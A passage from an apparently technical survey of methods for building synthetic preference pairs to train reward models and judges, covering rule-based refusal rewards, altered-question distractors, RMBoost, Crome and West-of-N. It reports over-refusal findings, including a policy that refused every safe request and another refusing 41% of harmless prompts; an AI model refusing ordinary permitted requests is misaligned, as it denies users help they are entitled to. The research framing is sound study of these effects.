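The less accurate judge labels pairs more accurately than the prompts do when the quality gap between the two responses is small, but less accurately when the gap is large. The more accurate judge does better than the prompts up to a gap of 2 and is about as accurate at 3. A generator that follows instructions more faithfully widens the gap, which makes the prompt-based labels more accurate. It also makes the pairs easier, and easy pairs soon stop contributing to training. A good judge is therefore more important for a developer who wants hard distractors than for one who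 is satisfied with obvious differences.

Keeping only the pairs on which the two labels agree improves accuracy further. With a gap of 2 and the less accurate judge, this discards 16% of pairs and raises accuracy from 92% to 97%.

The model rests on the assumptions that the judge's errors are random and that the prompts affect only quality. Both assumptions failed for LLaMA-7B, because its judgements of harmlessness were systematically wrong and the prompts also led it to open responses politely. It is more reliable to have people label a few hundred pairs and count how often they agree with each kind of label.

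### Graded responses on request

A developer can also ask for several levels of quality and get a ranked set. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI to teach a policy when and how to refuse. For a request that the policy should refuse, they had a model write four responses:

- an ideal refusal, with a short apology and a statement that it can't help
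- two flawed refusals, with randomly chosen faults such as judging the user or not following from the conversation
- a response containing the disallowed content

The generator was a model trained only to be helpful, so it would write the disallowed response too. A language model grader checked each response for the intended traits by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contains an apology. A moderation model and other quality filters also checked each response, and if it failed, the generator wrote another. This produced four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts.

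Mu and colleagues tuned the grader's questions on 518 responses they had labelled themselves. The largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy on these responses, and the next largest averaged 74.8%, so the check is useful only with a strong grader.

The ranked sets did not train a new reward model. They determined the weights in a small correction to an existing one:

total reward = reward model's score + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

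Each φᵢ is a number from the grader, such as its probability that the response judges the user, and wᵢ is the weight on it. There were about 20 such numbers for each type of request. The researchers chose the weights to minimise a hinge loss, which for each ranked pair is

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

If an ideal refusal scores 0.4 above a judgemental one, the loss is 0.6. Once the lead reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the weights. Because there were so few weights, about 300 prompts per category were enough to fit them, and a laptop could do it in minutes.

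Human evaluators rated the replies of three policies.

| Training signal for safety | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human preferences | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules with fitted weights | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, but the ranked sets probably contributed little to it. In a test with a smaller policy, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of fitting them. The harmonic mean of the two rates fell from 94.1% to about 93%, a drop of roughly one standard error. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the grader's answers during reinforcement learning.

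Their first attempt with human preferences shows more clearly why a set needs the right distractors. The resulting policy refused every safe request in the test. Annotators had ranked four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the sets for safe prompts included a bad refusal. Refusals thus appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model gave them almost the same score as helpful answers to safe requests. These data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a refusal as a distractor to every set for a safe prompt, and the table shows the corrected version.

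Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, apply similar grades to existing responses instead of prompting a model for a response of each quality. Llama-3.3-70B records attributes of each response, such as whether it refuses, and eight fixed rules turn these into one of five verdicts, from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance. Anyone can recompute a label from the stored attributes, but if the attributes are wrong, the label will be too. A policy trained by DPO on 465 pairs labeled this way refused 85% of toxic prompts, but also 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

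### Contrasting prompts with newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 broadly fits the 2023 pattern. As judges have improved, developers have relied on them more. Developers assign labels from the prompt that produced each response, without checking them, mainly when the label means "closer to this description" rather than "better". This evidence is indirect, because none of the projects described here repeated the relabelling test, and most trained a policy by DPO instead of training a separate reward model.

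Newer generators can match a requested grade, at least on average. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini a writing rubric and asked for responses that would earn a particular score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the responses out of 100 on the same rubric.

| Requested score | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14.1 | 23.1 |
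| None requested | 80.1 | 71.0 |
| Extremely high | 96.3 | 97.9 |

In the model above, this is a wide gap, but a response can score low on a rubric without being bad. One of the rubrics gives high scores to fragmented, illogical prose, so a clear and conventional film review scores low. Gallego therefore uses each pair twice, so that neither style gains a general advantage. The strange review is the chosen response when the instruction is to write unconventionally, and the distractor when the instruction is to write conventionally.

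*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) takes the same idea further by varying both the model and the prompt. The chosen responses came from GLM 4.5 Air, which was given a written description of a personality. The distractors came from the smaller model being trained, without the description. This departs from RLCD's advice to change as little as possible between the two responses. One of the 11 personalities gives harmful advice that looks helpful, so its chosen responses are deliberately worse for the user. After the full training, which also included text that the models wrote about themselves, the average correlation between three models' rankings of personality traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Either the shared description or imitation of the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, could have produced this result.

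Contrasting prompts sometimes failed when developers wanted a quality label. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the developers generated two responses with an instruction to be extremely detailed and two without it, and at first labelled the detailed ones as better. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, used as a judge, scored the 8-billion-parameter model's responses at an average of 3.25 with the plain prompt and 2.79 with the detailed one. A 30-billion-parameter model showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The developers concluded that such a label "is thus not a quality label" and chose the pairs by the judge's scores instead. The prompts did not meet RLCD's requirement that the positive prompt produce better responses, and the developers would not have noticed without a judge.

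*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompting strong language models to write subtly wrong answers as distractors for a reward model was unsuccessful, and that altering the question worked better. A subtly wrong response is harder to write than a low-scoring one, because it has to contain an error and still look correct.

Labeling responses by how they were produced worked somewhat better in *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to write scoring rubrics. Qwen3-8B writes the chosen response with a rubric in its prompt and the distractor without one. It is then rewarded for rubrics that lead a small judge to score the chosen response higher. Training on these pairs raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 26.2% to 48.4%. Policies trained with the rubrics improved much less, averaging 68.6% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for policies trained with the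 untrained model's rubrics. Other ways of constructing the pairs gave averages between 67.8% and 69.3%, so the choice of method mattered little.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, rely entirely on judges for the labels. They start with a criterion, such as citing primary sources, and collect 20 responses to each prompt from several models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every response from 1 to 10 twice, once for the criterion and once for overall quality without seeing the criterion. Two checks then serve the same purpose as RLCD's rules for writing prompts. First, they keep a prompt only if responses that meet the criterion score 0.5 to 2 standard deviations higher on overall quality than those that don't. Second, in each remaining pair, the chosen response must have higher scores for both the criterion and overall quality, and the gap in criterion scores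 must be at least 60% as large as the gap in overall scores.

A pair with A = 2 and B = 5 has a ratio of 0.4. Something other than the criterion probably explains most of the difference in quality, so the check removes the pair. However, the check can miss this problem. If A = 4 and B = 3, the ratio is 1, even if the gap in overall quality comes entirely from length.

DPO on 20,000 of these pairs raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.0% to 68.6%, while DPO on 35,000 human-labelled pairs raised it to 66.5%. On a creative writing benchmark, the synthetic pairs raised the model's score from 59.0 to 74.5, and the human-labelled pairs had no effect. Each result comes from a single training run. The two datasets also differ in both their responses and their labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the judges.

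## Answering an altered question or corrupting a good answer

Language models are poor at writing subtly wrong answers on request, so a developer can instead have the model give its best answer to a slightly different question. This produces a fluent response that doesn't properly answer the original question. The developer can also have the model edit an existing response to make it worse in a specified way, such as by making it less accurate or less complete.

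### A good answer to the wrong question

Researchers first used altered questions to test language models that act as judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't, but often looks more polished. For 92 pairs, GPT-4 rewrote the instruction so that a correct answer to the new version would resemble a correct answer to the original without being one. For example, it changed "smaller fish to fry" in a question to "bigger fish to fry", and ChatGPT's explanation of the familiar idiom served as the worse response. For another 134 pairs, the altered question was a similar instruction from the same dataset as the original.

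Zeng and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly for responses that looked good but were unhelpful. Most were either correct or obviously bad. Asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was "playing a game of hide and seek in the fraction". Only 47 pairs in LLMBar came from this method.

Altering a question doesn't produce a worse response if the new question means the same as the original. In one case, GPT-4 turned a question about why people feel remorse over immoral actions into one about why they feel guilt over unethical ones, so a good answer to the altered question also answers the original. The chosen response can also be wrong. A small LLaMA model gave the surface area of a cube with side 4 as 144, and Zeng and colleagues corrected this to 96 by hand. They checked every pair themselves, which is impractical for a training set of tens of thousands of pairs.

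### The Self-Taught Evaluator

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used altered questions to train a judge without any human preference labels. They started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and proceeded as follows:

1. Take 20,582 prompts that call for reasoning from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Have another model, Mixtral 8x22B, answer each prompt normally. This is the chosen response.
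3. Show Mixtral the prompt and its response, and ask for a modified prompt that is closely related but not equivalent, with a good answer to it. This answer is the distractor for the original prompt.
4. Have a judge compare the two responses 15 times, in writing, without telling it which is which. Keep one randomly picked assessment that favours the chosen response, or drop the pair if there is none.
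5. Fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write the assessments that remain.

Mixtral judged the pairs in the first round. In each later round, the newly trained Llama judged them, and fine-tuning restarted from the original Llama.

The trained judge reads two responses together, writes out its reasoning and names a winner, so it is not a reward model in the sense used here. The log ratio describes what a reward model would learn from the same pairs, rather than describing the judge directly. The distractor source q would consist of good answers to neighbouring questions. Since one model writes both responses, each meant as a good answer to its own question, most differences in style and skill cancel, and the reward measures how well a response fits the exact question asked. If answers to the original and altered questions contain errors equally often, correctness adds nothing to the score, just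 as with random distractors.

### What the filter lets through

The filter in step 4 removes fewer mislabelled pairs than one might expect. If the judge agrees with the label with probability p on each attempt, independently, the pair survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

When the two responses are equally good and p is 0.5, the pair almost always survives. Even when the distractor is better and the judge picks the chosen response only one time in ten, the pair survives 79% of the time.

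Wang and colleagues print a sample that is probably such a case. The user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses give 35% and show the same calculation in nearly the same words, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judge finds both correct and prefers the first for its slightly more specific term. Training on such examples teaches a judge to find reasons for preferring one response when there is no real difference. Requiring most of the 15 assessments to agree with the label would remove more of these pairs. However, it would also remove correctly labelled pairs that the judge usually gets wrong, and the judge could learn the most from those.

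### Large gains on RewardBench, small gains in agreement with people

The table compares the judge with versions that Wang and colleagues trained the same way on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations. All figures are RewardBench accuracies in percent.

| Training of Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
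| Altered questions, 1 round | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Altered questions, 5 rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 round | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 4 rounds | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The starting figure of 75.4 is slightly too low for this comparison. It matches the score that Lambert and colleagues list for the same model, but that score includes a fifth section of older human-preference data at half weight, which the other averages leave out. Without that section, the untrained model scores 76.1, so the gain over five rounds is 12.3 points.

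Comparing 88.3 with 85.6 also overstates the advantage of the synthetic data over human labels, because the first score was reached after five rounds and the second after one. After one round each, the human-labelled data were ahead by 1.7 points. After four rounds, the score with human-labelled data rose to 87.0. The remaining lead of the synthetic data comes from difficult chat. On the average of the other three sections, the human-labelled data are slightly ahead, at 90.3 against 89.7.

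Difficult chat, which accounts for about half of the total gain on RewardBench, is also the section that most resembles the synthetic training data. Lambert and colleagues report that 226 of its 456 items come from the two parts of LLMBar in which the worse response answers a similar question instead of the one asked. About half of the section therefore tests judges on the kind of distractor that Wang and colleagues trained theirs to reject.

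The overlap can't explain all of the gain. Most of the remaining gain came from safety, where the distractors are mainly harmful answers or unnecessary refusals. Altered questions also don't always raise the difficult chat score. When Wang and colleagues used coding prompts instead of reasoning prompts, it fell from 58.9 to 55.9 after one round.

The safety gain depended on which models wrote the responses and the assessments. One round raised the safety score to 85.7 when Mixtral wrote both, but only to 72.8 when Llama assessed Mixtral's responses. When Llama assessed its own responses, the score reached 85.0. This much variation makes it hard to attribute the gain to the distractors alone.

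Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, asking the model for a bad answer to the original question. With the same reasoning prompts and one round of training, the judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for altered questions. The simpler method therefore achieved about 60% of the improvement that altered questions produced over the untrained model. Some of that improvement probably came from practice at writing assessments, regardless of the kind of distractor used.

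Agreement with people changed much less on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbots' answers to 80 prompts. It went from 77.8% before training to 78.9% after five rounds, with no upward trend in between. GPT-4 reached only 79.1%, so there may have been little room to improve. On held-out human ratings from HelpSteer2, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The judge therefore got better at predicting some human preferences, but by less than its RewardBench scores suggest.

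A later judge shows a similar gap, with much smaller gains on human votes than on other tests. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on 17,000 altered-question pairs and 5,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write its reasoning and pick the response labelled better, regardless of their order. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench, and from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with checkable answers from another benchmark, PPE. On 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers, it went from 65.9% to 66.3%, which is within sampling error. The 8-billion-parameter version improved more on these votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%, perhaps because it started much lower.

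Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a variant that scores one response at a time from 0 to 10. It earns a reward when it gives the chosen response the higher score. This variant is closer to a reward model, though it still writes out its reasoning before giving a score.

RewardBench may also overstate how useful a judge is for best-of-N. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, point out that its pairs come from different models, so a judge can often find the better response by its style. They instead had judges choose among ten responses from the same model on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. Their measure is

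(score of the judge's picks − score of the default responses) / (score of the best possible picks − score of the default responses)

A score of 0 means that the judge's picks were no better than the default response, which the model produces by always taking the most likely next token. A score of 1 means that the judge always picked the best response. The Self-Taught Evaluator scored 0.095, compared with 0.113 for the best reward model and 0.177 for the best judge. Random picks scored −0.193 because the default response is usually better than a random sample. Training on altered questions thus produced a judge that is useful for selecting responses but achieves less than a tenth of the possible improvement.

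### Altered questions and planted errors compared

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, used both altered questions and deliberate errors, then left out each in turn. They wanted to correct six biases they had found in judges, such as a preference for longer responses or for specific-looking numbers and citations. At first they asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that would exploit a given bias, but it had trouble making them difficult enough, and specifying the error worked better.

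In 3,062 off-topic pairs, GPT-4 wrote the distractor by altering the question and answering the altered version. The chosen response came from GPT-3.5 or the source dataset. In 5,442 erroneous pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a distractor with one of five faults: a wrong fact, an unfinished answer, irrelevant additions, a missing part or a departure from the instruction. The prompt's example of a wrong fact is a description of the kookaburra as native to Korea.

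GPT-4 then checked that each altered question really differed from the original and that each erroneous answer really was wrong. Park and colleagues also dropped every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary preferences got right. Together, these filters removed about 60% of the pairs.

Strong models wrote all the distractors, while the chosen responses came from a variety of mostly weaker sources. The log-ratio formula implies that a reward model trained on these pairs alone would learn to penalise GPT-4's habits. This is useful up to a point, because GPT-4 wrote most of the chosen responses in other judges' training data. Park and colleagues warn that their pairs introduce a bias in the opposite direction and recommend them only as a supplement, as when they added the 8,504 pairs to 268,000 ordinary ones.

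The table shows the accuracy of a judge based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. HHH is a set of pairs that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Training data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, off-topic and erroneous pairs | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Without the off-topic pairs | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Without the erroneous pairs | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The off-topic pairs made a large difference on LLMBar, which contains many altered questions, and almost none on the other two tests. The erroneous pairs helped by 3 to 5 points on all three. This contrast is the clearest evidence that training on altered questions mostly teaches a judge to reject answers to altered questions. It also fits the Self-Taught Evaluator's small change on MT-Bench.

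Park and colleagues also used the pairs to improve an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. They trained a second reward model on the new pairs and part of the existing model's original data, then merged the weights of the two models. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7% on difficult chat and from 86.4% to 90.6% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 97.2% on ordinary chat. The merging may have contributed to these changes.

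In OffsetBias's own small test of the six biases, training on its pairs raised the reward model's correct choices from 7 to 14 out of 17 where the worse response was longer. Correct choices fell from 11 to 7 out of 12 where the worse response stated something familiar, such as the usual meaning of an idiom, instead of what the user had asked for. The test is too small for firm conclusions, but it suggests that the pairs don't correct every bias. As a judge for best-of-N in Zhou and colleagues' test, the OffsetBias model scored −0.020, slightly worse than always using the default response.

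### Writing the second response from the first

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) damages responses deliberately and more systematically. A language model first answers the prompt. The developer then decides whether the second response should be better or worse, which sets the preference label. Given its first response and a list of quality aspects, the model picks a few aspects and rewrites the response to be better or worse on them. To make a summary of a Reddit post worse on coverage and accuracy, for example, it might leave out a main point and get a detail wrong.

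Unlike methods that edit an existing response, RLCD generates its two responses from separate prompts, neither of which includes the other response. Editing lets the developer control what changes, but it can leave traces in the text. If every edit made the response worse, a reward model could learn to penalise edited text. RMBoost edits some responses to be better and others to be worse, so if the two labels are equally common, edited text is chosen as often as it is rejected.

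### The trade-off between wrong labels and unusual responses

Shen and colleagues compare methods by how far their data depart from ordinary preference data. Write P(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x. In ordinary data, the model writes both responses, y₁ and y₂, independently, and people assign the label l with probability P*(l | x, y₁, y₂). RMBoost picks l first, with probability P(l), and then draws y₂ from P(y₂ | x, y₁, l, I), where I is the editing instruction. Dividing the probability of an example under RMBoost by its probability in ordinary data gives the reweighting factor

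β = [P(l) × P(y₂ | x, y₁, l, I)] / [P*(l | x, y₁, y₂) × P(y₂ | x)]

Training on the synthetic data amounts to training on ordinary data with each example's loss multiplied by β, so the two would be equivalent if β were 1 for every example.

When a judge supplies the labels, the responses have the right distribution, so only wrong labels move β away from 1. Suppose 99% of people prefer response A to response B, and the judge reports the opposite of the human preference 10% of the time. People would favor B 1% of the time, but the judge favors it 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% = 10.8% of the time. The label favoring B therefore has a β of 10.8, and the label favoring A has a β of about 0.9.

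RMBoost produces fewer wrong labels, but its responses are more unusual. A model told to make a summary worse might add that the writer's sister is an astronaut, a mistake it would almost never make without that instruction. The label is correct, but P(y₂|x) is very small, so β is very large. The reward model is then trained on an error that will rarely appear in the responses it scores.

The formula also describes an ideal distractor. Suppose the editing model could produce exactly those worse responses that it might have written anyway, in their natural proportions. By Bayes' rule, this means

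P(y₂ | x, y₁, l, I) = P(y₂ | x) × P*(l | x, y₁, y₂) / P*(l | x, y₁)

and substituting it into the formula leaves β = P(l)/P*(l | x, y₁). This equals 1 if the developer asks for a worse response as often as a fresh sample would in fact be worse than y₁.

Shen and colleagues simplify β by cancelling P(l) against P*(l | x, y₁, y₂), which leaves only the two probabilities of y₂. They argue that adding a copy of each example with the responses swapped makes both labels equally common. Swapping does balance the labels across the dataset, but P*(l | x, y₁, y₂) concerns one particular pair, and swapping doesn't make people indifferent between its two responses. If a rewrite that should be worse turns out better, P* is close to 0 and β is large, just as when a judge mislabels a pair. RMBoost therefore avoids label noise only to the extent that the model follows its instructions.

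RMBoost's preset labels may not always be right. As a final check, Shen and colleagues had a judge compare the responses, and they dropped the roughly 25% of RMBoost pairs on which the judge disagreed with the preset label. The same check removed under 5% of RLCD's pairs. Shen and colleagues suggest that RLCD's pairs are easier to label because the responses differ in only one aspect. The judge may be wrong about many of the disputed pairs, but the figures don't support the idea that RMBoost does better than RLCD because its labels are cleaner.

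Shen and colleagues also estimated β with a small reward model and found that its median was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD. The RMBoost values also had a wider range, which they take as a sign of diversity, although according to their derivation any value far from 1 introduces bias.

### RMBoost's results by reward model

The experiments used PaLM 2-L to write the pairs and built reward models from four small language models. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from each original dataset. People labelled the question-answering and summarisation data, while UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4.

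| Reward model | Dataset | Original pairs | RMBoost pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Nano-1 | Question answering | 63.7% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini-Nano-1 | UltraFeedback | 79.7% | 74.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemini-Nano-1 | Summarisation | 74.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini-Nano-2 | Question answering | 67.6% | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Gemini-Nano-2 | UltraFeedback | 93.0% | 79.3% | 94.1% |
| Gemini-Nano-2 | Summarisation | 80.5% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
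| PaLM 2-XXS | Question answering | 70.3% | 64.1% | 75.0% |
| PaLM 2-XXS | UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| PaLM 2-XXS | Summarisation | 71.5% | 66.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 86.3% | 68.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 2B | Summarisation | 70.7% | 65.7% | 71.5% |

Training on synthetic pairs alone gave lower accuracy than training on the original pairs in every row, by 2 to 18 points, partly because the test pairs come from the same source as the original training pairs. Adding the synthetic pairs to the original ones improved accuracy in every row. When Shen and colleagues added pairs with judged labels to the original data, accuracy fell in all 11 cases. Adding RLCD's pairs raised it in nine.

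Individual differences in the table are less reliable than they look. Before rounding, all the figures for the Gemini and PaLM models are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each comes from only 256 test pairs. An accuracy of 70% would then have a standard error of about 3 points. The 10-point gain for Gemini-Nano-1 on UltraFeedback is also partly due to an unusually weak baseline, since the other reward models score between 86% and 93% on the same original data. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than any single gain. With Mistral-7B, a larger model, the gains were statistically significant but small, at 0.5 points on UltraFeedback and 0.4 on summarisation.

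When synthetic pairs were mixed with other data, RMBoost outscored RLCD by an average of 1.3 points across all the reward models and datasets. With synthetic pairs alone, RLCD matched or beat RMBoost in 5 of the 12 comparisons. RMBoost's longer prompts and responses used about 30% more tokens.

Shen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using Gemini-Nano-1 and mixed data.

| Pairs added to the original data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summarisation |
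|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| RMBoost | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |
| RMBoost without named aspects | 63.7% | 88.3% | 75.8% |
| RMBoost without the final filter | 67.4% | 89.1% | 77.3% |
| RMBoost with a demonstration as the chosen response | 68.8% | 89.5% | 79.3% |

When the model was told only to write a good or bad response, without named aspects, the synthetic pairs no longer helped on question answering. The filter made little difference, though it removes a quarter of the pairs. This fits the earlier result that a moderate share of wrong labels barely changes a reward model's ranking. In the last row, the chosen response came from the instruction-tuning data, and the model wrote only the distractor. This did better on two of the three datasets and saves a generation step, so developers with good demonstrations may need only the corruption half of the method.

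The quality and quantity of the synthetic pairs also mattered. On question answering, pairs from GPT-3.5 left Gemini-Nano-1 at 63.3%, no better than with the original data alone, while pairs from GPT-4 raised it to 66.0%. The successful mixtures were usually 30 to 50% synthetic. Accuracy fell in a pilot study that used seven synthetic pairs for every original one.

### Changing one quality at a time

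RMBoost's edits can change several qualities at once, so a reward model can't learn from them which change made the response worse. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method that tries to change only one. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites a good response to be worse on one quality, or a poor response to be better on one, with as few other changes as possible. The better version becomes the chosen response and the worse one becomes the distractor.

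Even a minimal edit usually changes something else. An answer that loses its explanation becomes less clear but also shorter, so the pair rewards length along with clarity. To counter this, Crome shows the same two responses again under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither response now answers the question, but the difference in length remains, and the tie label says that it is worth nothing. The loss on a tie with margin m is

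−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is lowest when m is 0. Crome does the same with the original pairs, much as Liu and colleagues' RRM labels two borrowed responses as a tie.

These ties don't strictly rule out a preference for length. Because a reward model also takes the question as input, it could learn to ignore length in off-topic responses but reward it in relevant ones, and still fit both kinds of label. The method works only if the model generalises from off-topic responses to relevant ones.

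Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with RRM. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

For the 9-billion-parameter model, Crome's lead over RRM comes mainly from safety, where it scored 84.1% against 73.1%. It was 3.3 points behind on difficult chat, and without the safety section its average would be about a point lower than RRM's. The two smaller models also improved on reasoning, by 6 and 10 points. A version that reads both responses together, as RRM originally did, had a larger lead of 5.3 points with Gemma-2-9B-IT. When the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote the edits instead of Gemini, that lead shrank to 2.6 points.

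Srivastava and colleagues also tested edits that should leave the ranking unchanged. In one variant, a model paraphrased a response. In another, it rewrote the worse response to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse one's style. Both variants were labeled as ties. Adding any kind of tie improved on training with the one-quality edits alone. Ties made by moving two existing responses to an unrelated question gave the best results on RewardBench. Matching the content worked best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model keeps its ranking when the text is paraphrased or contains irrelevant additions. Each rewrite risks accidentally changing the response's quality and making the tie label wrong. Using an unrelated question avoids this risk because the text of the responses stays the same.

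In the best-of-N test, Gemma-2-9B-IT generated N answers to each RewardBench prompt, Crome and a reward model trained only on the original pairs each picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% with 4 candidates, and won 45% and lost 22% with 32. Its lead grew because there were fewer ties, while its share of the comparisons with a winner stayed at about two-thirds.

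## Sampling many responses and keeping the best and the worst

A language model that edits an answer to make it worse often introduces mistakes it would never make unprompted. Sampling avoids this problem because a policy's answers to the same prompt vary in quality, and a developer can use a poor one as the distractor. These distractors are on-policy, but how they were made no longer determines which response is better, so the developer needs some way to judge them.

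### The West-of-N algorithm

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, leave that judgement to a first preference model. The name combines "worst-of-N" and "best-of-N", and the method has five steps:

1. Train a base model on existing preference pairs, such as human-labelled ones.
2. Sample N responses to each new prompt from the policy.
3. Use the base model to find the best and the worst of the N. The best becomes the chosen response and the worst becomes the distractor.
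4. Optionally, drop pairs on which the base model is unsure, or whose responses the policy was unlikely to write.
5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the new ones together.

The main experiments use 64 samples per prompt and equal numbers of original and new pairs. The base model takes two responses together and predicts which is better. This is usually more accurate than scoring each separately. Comparing every pair of the 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so Pace and colleagues use a tournament. After a first round of random pairings, they compare winners with winners until one response is left as the best, and losers with losers until one is left as the worst, which takes 94 comparisons in total. The new reward model scores one response at a time, as reinforcement learning requires.

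West-of-N is a form of self-training, in which one model's predictions on unlabelled data become the next model's labels. If N is 2, the base model labels every pair, including those it scores nearly the same. A larger N leaves only pairs with a wide gap in score. In the simple model used above for RLCD, where quality and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the judge ranks two random samples correctly 75% of the time. This rises to 92% for the best and worst of 5 samples, and 99% for the best and worst of 16.

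### The guarantee and its assumptions

The base model estimates the probability that one response is preferred to another. Pace and colleagues prove that if this estimate is never off by more than ε, then as N grows without limit, the label on a West-of-N pair is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

The proof is short. Let b and w be the best and worst responses according to the base model, and let a and d be any other two responses. Then

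P\*(b ≻ w) ≥ P(b ≻ w) − ε ≥ P(a ≻ d) − ε ≥ P\*(a ≻ d) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the base model's error. The middle step holds because West-of-N picks the pair on which the base model is most confident. If people would always prefer a to d, then P\*(a ≻ d) = 1 and the right-hand side is 1 − 2ε. The label is then right at least 90% of the time with ε = 0.05, but this guarantee falls to 50%, the same as random labeling, with ε = 0.25.

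The guarantee holds only if N is unlimited, a condition Pace and colleagues left out of the first version of the paper. The middle step covers only pairs among the N samples. If all 64 samples are about equally good, there is no pair on which everyone would agree, and the label can be close to random however small ε is.

The other assumption is that ε limits the error on every pair, which is much stronger than a low average error. Picking extremes tends to select the responses that the base model misjudges most. Suppose the model badly overrates one response in 100, perhaps because of its confident tone. Two samples include such a response 2% of the time, but 64 samples include one 47% of the time, and it will often become the chosen response. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no sign of it up to N = 64, as GPT-4's agreement with the labels kept rising with N.

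### Results with human preference data

Pace and colleagues trained the base model on half of the human pairs in each dataset and made West-of-N pairs from the prompts in the other half. This let them compare the new pairs with the human labels they replaced. The table reports accuracy on held-out human preferences. The policies and reward models in it are versions of T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters.

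| Training data | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 65.5% | 70.2% |
| Half, plus RLCD pairs | 68.8% | 65.6% | 72.1% |
| Half, plus AI-judged pairs | 71.1% | 66.1% | 69.9% |
| All the human pairs | 71.6% | 66.1% | 72.3% |
| Half, plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 66.7% | 72.3% |

West-of-N did at least as well as doubling the human data on all three tasks. However, some of the gain probably comes from training a reward model that scores responses one at a time on the judgements of a base model that compares them. The base models, trained on the same half of the data, scored 72.5%, 66.9% and 71.4%, so on Reddit the new reward model only matched its base model. The gains were smaller when the base model also scored responses one at a time.

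The quality of the original data also matters. West-of-N raised accuracy on Reddit from 60.3% to 61.1% with a base model trained only on RLCD pairs, and from 68.6% to 69.9% with one trained on AI-judged pairs. Both gains are smaller than the 1.6 points with human data, which is consistent with the guarantee if the weaker base models had a larger ε.

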